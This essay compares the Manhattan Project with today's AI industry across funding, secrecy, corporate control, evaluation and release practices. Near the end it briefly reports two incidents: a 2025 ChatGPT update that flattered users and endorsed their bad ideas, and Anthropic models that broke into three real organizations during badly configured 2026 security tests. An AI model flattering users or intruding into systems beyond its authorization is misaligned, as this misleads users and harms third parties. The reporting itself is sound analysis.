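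The crisis also suggests a different lesson about crash programmes, which is that spending on several approaches at once is partly a way of coping with not knowing which will work. The project survived a serious gap in its knowledge because it was already working on uranium and implosion alongside the plutonium gun. Ord suggests that if the physicists had foreseen the problem, they might have given up on plutonium, which was eventually used in more bombs than uranium was.

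### Improving AI without a theory of intelligence

Martin and Halina's statement that nobody understands the principles of intelligence is still true in 2026, but the evidence on how far a field can progress without understanding them has changed. In 2023 Patel told Rhodes that researchers had found "scaling laws", regular patterns in which larger models do better at predicting text and at reasoning, and were extending the curves to see where they led.

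Measurements since then suggest that this was a reasonable bet. METR, a research organization that tests AI, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at one hour and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at more than five. METR later found that its method had overstated recent models' results by up to 20 per cent, but the improvement over those nine months is still large.

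This weakens the claim that a crash programme needs known principles. A dependable trend can be enough to justify spending, at least for a while. But Martin and Halina said only that a programme without known principles would be riskier, and a trend does carry risks that a theory doesn't. Critical-mass theory explained how measurements on tiny samples related to the behaviour of a bomb that nobody had built. Nobody can work out in the same way which particular abilities a model will have at ten times the size. The trend could also level off, and no theory predicts when.

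Los Alamos also shows why a successful prediction can be misleading. In 1944 the theorists predicted the critical mass of a small test reactor, the Water Boiler, almost exactly. They admitted that this was partly luck, because they had had to make some blind assumptions. Early estimates of the bombs' critical masses were also close to the final values, which Mark Chadwick attributes to errors that happened to cancel. A curve that has fitted several generations of AI models deserves some trust, but less than it would if people understood why it fits.

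### Knowing when the goal has been reached

The bomb's clearest advantage over AGI is that success was easy to recognize. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, explains that most of the scientists were never confident enough in implosion to use it in combat without a full-scale test. The physicist Norman Ramsey reportedly bet that the explosive yield would be zero. The Army had a 214-ton steel vessel, nicknamed Jumbo, made to hold the plutonium if the device failed. The Trinity explosion showed at once that the device worked. Enrico Fermi roughly estimated its power by dropping scraps of paper and seeing how far the blast carried them.

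The Trinity test proved only the implosion design. The United States dropped the uranium gun-type bomb on Hiroshima without a full-scale test because the laboratory had tested every component and thought failure very unlikely. Still, both designs had the same simple standard of success, a nuclear explosion, and no one who saw either explosion could dispute the result.

AGI has nothing like this, as the argument over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best AI models scored below 1 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), which the foundation published the day Astra launched, reports two scores. Astra got 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9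 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, and said it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

People therefore disagreed about which score to count, and even a perfect score would not have settled whether the model was generally intelligent. Martin and Halina had predicted this kind of problem based on animal research, where scientists have long argued over what counts as a proper test of intelligence. They also accepted that narrow goals, such as beating the best human at chess, are easy to check. A company can build very capable systems by pursuing a series of narrower goals, without an agreed test for AGI. But a government that paid for "a Manhattan Project for AGI" would have trouble saying when the project was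 finished.

### Whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer and Teller were leading a study of what became the hydrogen bomb when Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It would be hotter than anything previously seen on Earth, perhaps hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction might spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later called it "the ultimate catastrophe". Further calculations by the group convinced even Teller that the atmosphere could not ignite. Ord explains that the danger had appeared only because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic.

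The physicists could compare the heat gained with the heat lost because they knew the composition and density of air, could calculate the energy of each reaction from the masses of the nuclei, and had a theory of how fast hot gas radiates energy. They had not measured how often nitrogen nuclei would fuse, but they could assume a very high rate and check whether the air still cooled. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin made this argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report. They found that the losses always outweighed the gains, but recommended more work on the subject.

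Ord is less comfortable with this episode than people who tell it as a false alarm. Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking the calculation, and the scientists had a strong reason to want a reassuring answer. He compares it with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons and it yielded three times as much. Much of the extra yield came from a form of lithium in the fuel that the designers had assumed would contribute nothing. The comparison is a little harsh, since the designers of Castle Bravo were making a best estimate, while the 1946 report deliberately assumed the worst about fusion rates. But Ord is right to worry about a process that everyone has left out, because pessimistic figures give no protection against it.

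An equivalent for AI would require a quantity that limits what a system of any design can do and that developers could calculate before building it. Chips and electricity limit how much computing a company can do, but nobody knows how to convert an amount of computing into an amount of harm. Companies test their models instead, which is more like Trinity than the 1942 calculation because the system already exists when the results come in. Test results also carry over to new conditions less reliably than findings about nitrogen, which behaves the same way everywhere. Astra's score rose by 37 points when the software around it changed.

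Some of the remedies Ord suggests for 1942 don't require an equation. The project could have asked one group to make the strongest possible case against going ahead, and a separate group to study the danger without seeing the first group's reasoning. An AI company could do both before training a new model, which would give it a better-informed judgement but not a proof.

### How Ord uses the bomb as a precedent

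Ord accepts most of the differences Martin and Halina list. He expects advanced AI to come from companies, and perhaps open academic projects, rather than from national programmes like those of the 1940s, and he warns against drawing too much from a single case. He compares the history of the bomb to another traveller's account of a nearby country, which can alert people to dangers without serving as a map. This position is hard to refute, but it means each lesson needs its own justification.

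His most useful lesson concerns mistakes that nobody rechecked. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. They never repeated the measurement properly, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies kept sabotaging. The Americans spent two years assuming that a bomb should use slow neutrons, which would have made it fizzle, until the British corrected them. Neither problem was especially hard, but each programme lost time because people treated an early answer as settled. That could happen as easily in a software company as in a physics laboratory.

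Ord also notes that scientists mean two different things by a "conservative" assumption. In 1939 Fermi thought it conservative to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume one would happen and take precautions. Ord saw the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. AI researchers there thought it conservative to assume progress would not be faster than expected, while safety specialists thought it conservative to assume it would be faster.

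His evidence on planning is weaker. He credits accurate scheduling for two very different bombs being ready within three days of each other. But three days is the gap between the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the weather helped to decide those dates. The first plutonium device had exploded in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima.

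## Does it matter that companies rather than a wartime state are building AI?

In his interview with Patel, Rhodes dismissed calls for new Manhattan Projects, partly because of differences in money and authority. He said nobody was "starting a startup" with an investment company's money to build the bomb. It was a secret government project, he said, and people who gave the secret away would go to jail. "A startup with investors" fairly describes Anthropic and what OpenAI became.

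Companies also did most of the building for the Manhattan Project, but the government owned the plants and the bombs, paid for the failures and decided what to do with the result. AI companies now do most of that themselves.

### What Army command meant

General Groves could order a factory built before the scientists knew what would go inside it. Rhodes told Patel that Groves took the scientists' order-of-magnitude estimates for the Oak Ridge plants and told the builders to start laying concrete. Groves also set the rules for choosing sites. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Richard Rhodes’ Interview*, from 2013, Rhodes says the sites had to be at least 200 miles from a coast because nobody could rule out German or Japanese aircraft reaching the United States.

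The Army could also get materials ahead of other buyers. During the war a federal board rationed steel, copper and machinery by giving each order a priority rating. Within days of his appointment in September 1942, Groves won the right to use the highest rating, AAA, by threatening to tell the President that the board was obstructing the project. When there was too little copper to wind the electromagnet coils at Oak Ridge, the Treasury lent the Army more than 12,000 tons of silver for them.

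No AI company can send a late supplier a AAA priority order, as Groves could. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

The congressional commission on China that recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024 wanted AI companies to have a similar privilege. According to Cowan, in *The Soldier’s Servant*, it asked for the "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which puts a contract ahead of everything else in a supplier's order book. The commission only advises Congress, so Cowan goes too far in taking the request to mean that the federal government wants to treat AI as a weapons programme. The commission also wanted the money to go to the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so even this official proposal looks more like a subsidy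 for private industry than like Oak Ridge.

The Army was also the only customer, so nobody had to find buyers for plutonium and no plant had to cover its costs. Windows on Theory points out that the project paid for rival methods at the same time because its leaders cared more about speed than about saving money. AI companies duplicate one another's work too, but the Army could combine its rival methods without the negotiation that competing owners would have needed. In 1945 it began running the three methods of separating uranium at Oak Ridge in sequence. One plant enriched the uranium slightly, a second enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment.

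### Gathering the experts

Martin and Halina thought the concentration of experts was another condition AI could not meet. In the 1930s, many of Central Europe's best physicists and mathematicians fled to the United States as American physics was maturing. Martin and Halina wrote that when the country entered the war, almost everyone with the most relevant talents could be conscripted to build the bomb. AI researchers, by contrast, work for profit-seeking businesses, so they are spread out and pursue different goals.

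Oppenheimer had to persuade the senior scientists to join, so "conscripted" isn't quite the right word for them. He went from campus to campus and could not tell them what the work was. By Rhodes's account, he took each recruit for a walk, away from any hidden microphones, and said that the work would certainly end this war and might end all war. Some people turned him down or kept their distance. The physicist Isidor Rabi would come only as a visiting adviser, and Meitner, who had first explained fission, refused to work on a bomb at all. The Army originally planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform, but gave this up after Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and the University of California ran the laboratory under contract.

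The experts were also spread out, with large groups at Chicago, Berkeley and Columbia University. Groves spent much of the war on trains between the sites, and had advisers from one site ride with him to the next so they could talk on the way.

Martin and Halina are still right about the single goal. A physicist who disliked Los Alamos could leave but had no rival American bomb project to join, whereas AI researchers can move to another AI company. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a public argument about the dangers of AI, had previously worked at OpenAI, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. People who change employers take some of their knowledge with them, so the companies are less separate than their accounts suggest.

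But profit can also concentrate experts. Hansen's *Tech titans with ulterior motives*, a review of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, summarizes Hao's argument that the big companies draw the top researchers, and the computers they need, into private organizations that outsiders cannot examine. Martin and Halina expected that only a coercive state could gather experts on a wartime scale. High salaries and scarce chips have partly concentrated them without such a state, though at several companies rather than under a single employer.

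### The companies that built the bomb

Contractors employed most of the project's workers. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Union Carbide ran the gas-barrier plant at Oak Ridge, which other firms designed and built. Chrysler made the vessels that held the barriers. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Kodak, ran the electromagnetic plant.

DuPont's contract repaid its costs and added a fee of one dollar. The company accepted these terms partly out of patriotism and partly to protect itself. In the 1930s a Senate inquiry had examined the profits that DuPont and other firms made from munitions in the First World War, and critics called them merchants of death. DuPont did not want to face that charge again over a weapon far worse than gunpowder. It also gave up any claim to patents from the work, and the government agreed to cover its losses. Groves later recalled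 that the auditors asked for 33 cents back because the job had finished early. Other contractors took ordinary fees, so DuPont's was not typical of business in general.

In the 1940s, the government owned the factories, the patents and the bombs. When General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont in 1946, the plant remained public property. Today, an AI company owns the model it trains, and a government that wants to use the model usually buys access like any other customer.

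Several critics of the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's plan to combine the Energy Department's resources with those of technology companies, point to this difference. An opinion writer in the South China Morning Post accepts that firms such as Chrysler and DuPont took part in the Manhattan Project, but argues that Washington has since gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". A commentary from the legal-affairs publisher CAFE contrasts the bomb, which the government owned and developed during a war declared by Congress, with Genesis, a platform whose commercial terms are still undecided. "Tenant" describes the government's use of a company's model quite well, but it fits Genesis as a whole less well because the Energy Department still owns its national laboratories, including Los Alamos, and pays contractors to run them, much as the Army did.

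The columnist in Mint goes further and calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" because the American government "initiated and oversaw the entire enterprise". The government did oversee it, but the first push came from Szilard and Einstein, private citizens lobbying a president, and much of the second came from British scientists. The columnist also believes that the government understood exactly what science it was dealing with. Groves's advisers did, but Rhodes told Patel that he didn't know how much Roosevelt understood.

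The government also decided whether to use the bomb, and DuPont had no say in that. In AI, the company makes the first decision about use when it chooses whether to release a model. Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, compares the heads of the leading AI firms with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Altman and Amodei, she writes, are "single individuals making consequential decisions" about releasing models that could harm millions of people. She adds that the harm would come later and indirectly, through other people's misuse of the models. She is comparing AI firms with postwar launch rules, so her comparison does not show that the Manhattan Project spread power more widely. Polls find that most Americans are also uneasy about the president's sole authority.

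Some people in AI think the state should take charge. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a startup is "simply not equipped" to run the country's most important defence project, and that nobody should want "random CEOs" to have the nuclear button. He predicts that the leading laboratories will merge, more or less voluntarily, under the government. His case depends on AI becoming a decisive weapon soon, and on governments handling it better than companies would.

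The AI laboratories have so far remained separate and private, but the government can pressure them. In 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, reportedly to make the company hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms. DuPont never faced such a threat because it had agreed from the start that it would not own the technology.

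### What people forget when they ask for another Manhattan Project

Wellerstein's 2013 essay predates the present AI industry, but it gives good reason to doubt that state command made the bomb project responsible. He thinks people who call for a new Manhattan Project forget most of the conditions that made the original possible, starting with secrecy, which he says overrode every other concern.

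One of those conditions was that hardly anyone could ask about the money. Wellerstein quotes Vannevar Bush telling Roosevelt that defending a funding request before a congressional committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy, so the early money came from the President's discretionary funds. Officials turned away congressmen who tried to investigate. Later they told a small group of them about the project, so that the group could approve further requests and keep the others quiet. The cost rose to five times Bush's estimate without public argument.

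The technology companies look surprisingly open by comparison. The four largest builders of data centres tell investors every quarter what they expect to spend. Their combined public guidance for 2026 rose from over $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October, according to Fitzgerald's table. A shareholder in Amazon knows far more about the cost of its data centres than most senators knew about the cost of Oak Ridge. But shareholders mainly want to know whether the spending will pay off, whereas a congressional committee might have asked what the project was for.

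Wellerstein also thinks people forget that the Manhattan Project's purpose changed. Its founders wanted a bomb to deter Germany from using one. Most of the people in charge later came to assume they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and the target became Japan. He calls this mission creep and blames secrecy for hiding it. Something similar has happened in AI without much secrecy. OpenAI began as a non-profit research laboratory with safety as its priority and, in Hansen's summary of Hao, became a profit-driven company because it needed billions of dollars from Microsoft to build larger models. Both projects kept their technical goal, but their reason for pursuing it changed. This suggests that mission creep is a risk of large, expensive projects whether a state or a company runs them.

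The wartime government also did little long-term planning. The Secretary of War did not appoint a committee to think about the end of the war until May 1945, two months before the first test. The committee spent much of its effort on publicity and on domestic legislation that Congress almost immediately rejected. Wellerstein judges that the United States ended the war with no coherent policy on atomic energy at home or abroad. This gives some reason to doubt that a state would plan further ahead than companies in building AI.

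He would accept another Manhattan Project, "warts and all", against a danger comparable to the fear of a Nazi atomic bomb. For other purposes he suggests looking at the Human Genome Project, in which government laboratories, universities and companies worked for years on a shared goal and produced tools that others could use. He admits that it has critics too. It is arguably closer to AI than the bomb is, since it also mixed public science with commercial interests.

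### How the spending compares

Martin and Halina's most outdated claim is that no AI project came near the bomb's cost. They thought that only a wealthy state with a single-minded purpose could fund a technical project on that scale, and then probably only in wartime. They allowed that the world might spend that much on AI over several decades.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend roughly $725 billion in 2026 on lasting assets such as buildings and machines. La Nación puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $36 billion in today's money, so the four companies planned to spend about 20 times as much in a single year.

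That calculation adjusts for inflation but not for economic growth. The United States produced about $228 billion of goods and services in 1945, so the project's $2 billion was roughly 0.9 per cent of one year's output. The same share of the 2026 economy, at roughly $32 trillion, would be $280 billion. By this measure the four companies are paying for about two and a half Manhattan Projects, which is still a lot but far fewer than 20.

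Both versions compare a project that lasted about four years with one year of company spending. In its most expensive year the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American output. The companies' $725 billion is about 2.3 per cent, nearly six times as much. (This flatters the companies a little, because they also build data centres abroad.)

The total also combines the spending of four competitors, each with its own plans. Amazon's share is the largest, at $220 billion. That would pay for six Manhattan Projects at today's prices, so Amazon could spend five-sixths of the money on other things and still match the bomb project's cost. But as a share of national output, the Manhattan Project would equal $280 billion in 2026. No single company spends that much, so Martin and Halina's point about one concentrated effort still partly holds.

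A good deal of the money is not for AI. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are expanding their general cloud services, and that Meta needs computing power for its social networks as well as its AI models. The same data centre can do both kinds of work on the same day, so any division of the spending would be partly arbitrary. But the capital spending figure also leaves out researchers' salaries and the running costs of the buildings, which the Manhattan Project's $2 billion mostly included. It excludes companies beyond these four, too. SpaceX alone planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

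None of these adjustments makes it true that AI is nowhere near the bomb in cost. Martin and Halina's mistake was to generalize from projects that had nothing to sell. They cite the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 when its expected cost had reached $12 billion. Nobody could have repaid that money by selling physics results, or the cost of Hanford by selling plutonium in 1944. AI companies could raise money on a wartime scale during peacetime because investors expected to be repaid from sales.

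### Duty and greed

Theodore Kim and Shelly Lesher argue that the real difference is why people do the work. In *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, a July 2023 opinion piece in the San Francisco Chronicle, they write that a sense of duty drove the nuclear scientists, while greed drives AI. The physicists included terrified Jewish refugees trying to build a bomb before Hitler did. Kim and Lesher call AI a "cash-in on the next big Silicon Valley fad", with venture capitalists and hedge fund managers in charge instead of scientists and generals. They don't name Altman, but their article links to the New York Times profile that made his dinner remark public.

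Kim is a professor of computer science at Yale, and Lesher is a professor of physics at the University of Wisconsin, La Crosse. The newspaper does not present either as a historian, and they make at least one historical error. They write that the advisory committee Oppenheimer had chaired revoked his security clearance, but the Atomic Energy Commission itself did so.

They are right that fear of Hitler brought many scientists to the project. The scientists' departure after the war supports this too, since people who had come for money or power would have had reasons to stay. Rhodes told Patel that the average age at Los Alamos was 27, that most of the staff had interrupted their careers to come, and that the place "just emptied out" once they could return to their universities.

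But duty was never the only motive. Kim and Lesher think that Edward Teller, who pushed for the hydrogen bomb, is a better match for today's AI executives than Oppenheimer. Rhodes told Patel that the hydrogen bomb was Teller's "bid for history", just as the fission bomb had been Oppenheimer's. Szilard, the physicist Amodei identifies with, bargained with the Army in 1943 over his patents on the chain reaction and settled for about $15,400. The money covered months of unpaid research and his lawyers' fees, so he was hardly being greedy, but he did care who owned the invention. DuPont's one-dollar fee helped protect the company's reputation.

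The evidence on AI is mixed as well. OpenAI's change from a charity into a business best supports Kim and Lesher's view. They also point to the millions of badly paid people who label data for the companies, and compare them with the young women who ran the uranium machines at Oak Ridge. On the other side, Coxon quit Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies signed a letter asking the government to develop ways to slow the technology down.

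Prospect's writer is suspicious of such warnings because he or she thinks the industry benefits from a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are too powerful for anyone else to understand. That is a fair reason to discount a warning from an executive who keeps building AI, but a weaker reason to discount one from someone who resigns, because that person gives something up.

Kim and Lesher also say that AI has no patriotic or public-service purpose, but this is too simple. Cowan cites a 2021 report in which a national commission urged the armed forces to be ready to field AI by 2025 so that the United States could compete with China. The commission's chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Cowan remarks that many of its members would go on to build the systems it recommended. They may well have been sincere patriots, but they also stood to gain from the policy,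 and it is hard to see how an outsider could separate the two motives.

Adam Tooze draws much the same contrast in *Against historic normalization* (2026), where he says that "political economy" separates AI from the Manhattan Project. He sets the bomb-makers "wrestling with their souls" against an industry that runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". His language is as rude as anything in Kim and Lesher, but his argument is about finance and doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives. He repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, whereas the American economy now depends on the AI boom.

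The first half of that claim is sound. The bomb took well under 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war, and few investors knew it existed. The second half is a forecast, which market movements in October 2026 only partly supported. After the four companies published their quarterly results, investors worried about the cost of AI cut the combined value of the largest technology firms by nearly $900 billion, according to Finance.ua. Some of those investors might have welcomed slower spending, but a sudden halt could hurt chip makers, builders and lenders. Alphabet was planning to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta $95 billion, to help pay for the construction.

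If an AI company stopped its work, the people inside it would still face debts and investors expecting a return. The Los Alamos physicists did not have this problem when they went home in 1945, because the Treasury had already paid for everything and nobody expected a return.

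## Can wartime secrecy be compared with public product launches?

AI companies have to show their products to potential customers, whereas the managers of the Manhattan Project tried to hide even its existence. In March 2023, Altman told the podcaster Kara Swisher that OpenAI's work requires "continual deployment in the world". Conant quotes the phrase in Alta and thinks Altman sounded like Oppenheimer, convinced that the technology had too much momentum to stop.

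The Manhattan Project and AI development differ less in secrecy than they appear to. The bomb project's secrecy failed more often than is commonly assumed, and AI companies now keep some of their most capable models from the public.

The main scholarly study is Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of nuclear secrecy in the United States. Wellerstein argues that people built up this secrecy decision by decision, and that it did not follow automatically from the nature of the bomb. In his account, their reasons kept changing, from hoping that German physicists would not think about chain reactions to keeping Congress from closing the project down. In Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-11* (2023), a scholarly discussion of the book, Wellerstein lists their methods, including stamps, fences, code names, false stories, hidden budgets and prosecution.

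### How the physicists began it

Scientists were the first to try to keep fission secret, and they failed. In March 1939 Szilard and Fermi, at Columbia University, found that uranium releases neutrons when it splits, which a chain reaction requires. Szilard wanted to keep the finding secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to science but agreed to accept a majority vote.

Weart describes the plan in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would comply, and feared losing funding for their nuclear power research if somebody else published first. In April they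 published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon warned their governments.

Szilard tried again after the war began. In April 1940 the government's Uranium Committee offered him nothing, though an admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists might censor themselves. In June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, did roughly that, using his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his group was deciding what American physicists could publish on fission, without government involvement.

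Scientists who voluntarily withheld their results may have done more to hinder Germany than the Army's later secrecy did. In the spring of 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant graphite would work in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, and George Pegram, a senior colleague, finally asked him to hold it back. Weart thinks publishing the figure could have corrected the German mistake about graphite. The discoverers of plutonium also had to wait until after the war for their letters to be published (Inference, 2021).

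### The Army's system

In March 1942 Roosevelt approved the Army's part in the project and asked for "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide the project's existence.

Groves's main tool was compartmentalization, the rule that workers learn only what their own tasks require. At Oak Ridge, young women kept the needles on the uranium machines within a set range without knowing what the machines did. The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. Oppenheimer could not run the Los Alamos laboratory that way. In a memorandum of June 1943 he looked for a middle course between Groves's rule and the free exchange that most of his scientists wanted, and the laboratory held regular meetings where senior staff heard about one another's problems.

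Newspapers and radio stations censored themselves at the government's request. In 1943, according to Gizmodo, the Office of Censorship asked editors to print nothing about atom smashing, cyclotrons, heavy water or a list of elements that included uranium and thorium. The list gave editors a fair idea of which elements mattered, and they faced no fines for ignoring the request. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press ran a story about a guarded "mystery city" in New Mexico. It named Los Alamos and its scientific director, gave a rough location and reported local talk of huge explosions. Groves stopped other publications from following it up. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* that Groves also considered having the reporter drafted and sent to the Pacific, but the man turned out to be in his sixties.

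People inside the project had more to fear. The Espionage Act of 1917 allowed long prison terms for giving away defence information, and death in wartime for passing it to the enemy. Rhodes told Patel that when Rotblat left Los Alamos, Groves threatened to jail him in case he talked. Groves could also punish people without taking them to court. When security officers suspected Oppenheimer's student Rossi Lomanitz, on fairly weak grounds, Groves revoked his draft exemption and had him sent to the Pacific.

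### Keeping Congress and Truman out

By Wellerstein's account, the project's leaders worried about Congress because it could stop the bomb by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate. Germany probably could not stop the bomb even if it learned of the project. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel of Michigan complained to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that nobody would tell him what the money was for. He had heard that a barrel of what the project was making would keep Berlin burning for a year. Engel threatened to attack the budget in public, but Stimson refused to explain and Engel eventually gave way.

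In June 1943, Senator Harry Truman was leading an inquiry into war spending when his staff began asking about land the Army was buying near Pasco, Washington, for the Hanford reactors. OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, records that Stimson asked him to leave the site alone and that he agreed. By that July he had heard a rumour about its purpose, and he wrote to a former Senate colleague that the land was for a plant connected with a secret weapon.

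Roosevelt did not tell Truman about the bomb even after Truman became vice president in January 1945, as Wellerstein notes on his blog, Restricted Data. Stimson mentioned the project to Truman after Roosevelt's death on 12 April. TIME's *Crossing the Moral Threshold* puts Truman's first substantial briefing 13 days after he took the oath as president. Because of the secrecy, the elected official most likely to need the information had less than four months before Hiroshima to learn about a weapon that others had been working on for years.

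### Spies and missing papers

After the war, the Army advertised the bomb as the best-kept secret of the conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites the Army's own history for the figure of more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorized disclosures. By the summer of 1945, many politicians and journalists in Washington knew that a new atomic weapon was coming.

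The worst failures of secrecy came from people working on the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist there, passed on cruder sketches. Groves later admitted to Congress that his censors had been better at stopping leaks to the press, to allies and to legislators than at catching spies.

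Silence about the research also helped reveal the project. In 1942 Georgi Flerov, the Soviet physicist who wrote to Stalin about uranium, looked through foreign journals and found that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb. Breit's committee had withheld papers so thoroughly that their absence was noticeable even in Russia. Flerov was not Moscow's first source, since Soviet agents had been reporting on British work since 1941, but he reached his conclusion without them. In early 1945 a group of visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Security officers looked for a leak, and the visitors said that any technical person could have worked it out.

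Windows on Theory describes the project as secret from the public but known to America's adversaries. That is true of the Soviet Union but overstates what Germany knew. In August 1945, ten German scientists whom the British were secretly recording in a country house were so surprised by the news of Hiroshima that some suspected propaganda. Wellerstein thinks Groves owed much of this secrecy to luck.

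Historians disagree about how much the spies mattered. Rhodes estimates that they saved the Soviet Union about two years, according to Windows on Theory. Wellerstein leans towards thinking that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb at about the same time without them, because its main difficulty was finding enough uranium ore. Both could be partly right, since a stolen design reduces design work but doesn't make ore easier to find. Wellerstein says in the book that he still doesn't know whether nuclear secrecy works at all.

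### What the Army chose to publish

Six days after Hiroshima, the War Department released the Smyth Report, a nearly 200-page official history of the project. Henry Smyth had begun writing it in 1944. A 1943 agreement required British consent to its release, and on 2 August 1945 Groves, Stimson and James Conant were still arguing with British officials about it. Truman made the final decision after both bombs had fallen.

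The Smyth Report was partly meant to protect secrecy. Officials expected reporters and scientists to search less for further details if the public received a generous account. Smyth wrote mostly about physics, because physicists everywhere already knew much of it, and left out the engineering, which the Army valued more. Readers therefore learned a great deal about fission and little about the work of the chemists, metallurgists and engineers. Wellerstein thinks this encouraged the belief that the bomb depended on one deep scientific secret. It may also have helped create the image of a small band of geniuses that AI executives still use. Soviet scientists read the report in a Russian translation.

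Congress then made secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a legal category called "restricted data" for practically all information about making atomic weapons or bomb fuel. This information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if no official has marked it secret. The government can therefore classify work a private person did without its help. The Federation of American Scientists calls this power constitutionally questionable and says the government last used it in 2001.

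### Releasing a model to learn about it

A company that deploys an AI model typically goes through these steps:

1. It trains the model, tests it, and often lets some outside testers try it.
2. It publishes a document, usually called a system card, that describes the results.
3. It releases the model to customers or to everyone.
4. It watches how people use and misuse the model, then adjusts or withdraws it.

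OpenAI defended this approach in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), arguing that a gradual introduction gives people and governments time to understand the technology and write rules for it. Italy's experience gives this argument some support. In March 2023 its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later with clearer privacy notices and a check on users' ages. The regulators could act because they could use the product and see what it did with people's data, whereas Engel had only his rumour about the barrel.

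But people who can see a technology do not always want to restrain it. Michael Falcone of Harvard, a reviewer in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, cites Wellerstein's account of the hydrogen bomb. Once Americans heard that such a weapon was possible, they were so eager to stay ahead that Truman could hardly refuse to build it. ChatGPT's early popularity likewise gave other companies a reason to release their own chatbots quickly.

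Learning from use also means that users encounter the faults first. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that made it flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its testers had found the new version slightly off. The company released it anyway because the measured results looked good, then withdrew it within days. This is a fair example of this method working, but for those days hundreds of millions of people were part of a test they hadn't agreed to.

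The Manhattan Project also subjected the public to this kind of exposure, despite its secrecy. Fallout from the Trinity test drifted over ranches and villages in New Mexico, and the Army told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. Hanford released radioactive iodine into the air from its first months of operation, and people living downwind did not learn how much until 1986. People in both places bore the risk without seeing the technology or having any chance to object.

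AI can also affect people before its makers release it, so keeping a model off the market protects outsiders only if the company can contain it during testing. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models, one of them for internal use only, had broken into three real organizations during badly configured security tests going back to April.

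### Withheld models in 2026

"Continual deployment" never fully described what OpenAI did. In 2019 the company held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in the same month as Altman's interview with Swisher, left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing both competition and safety.

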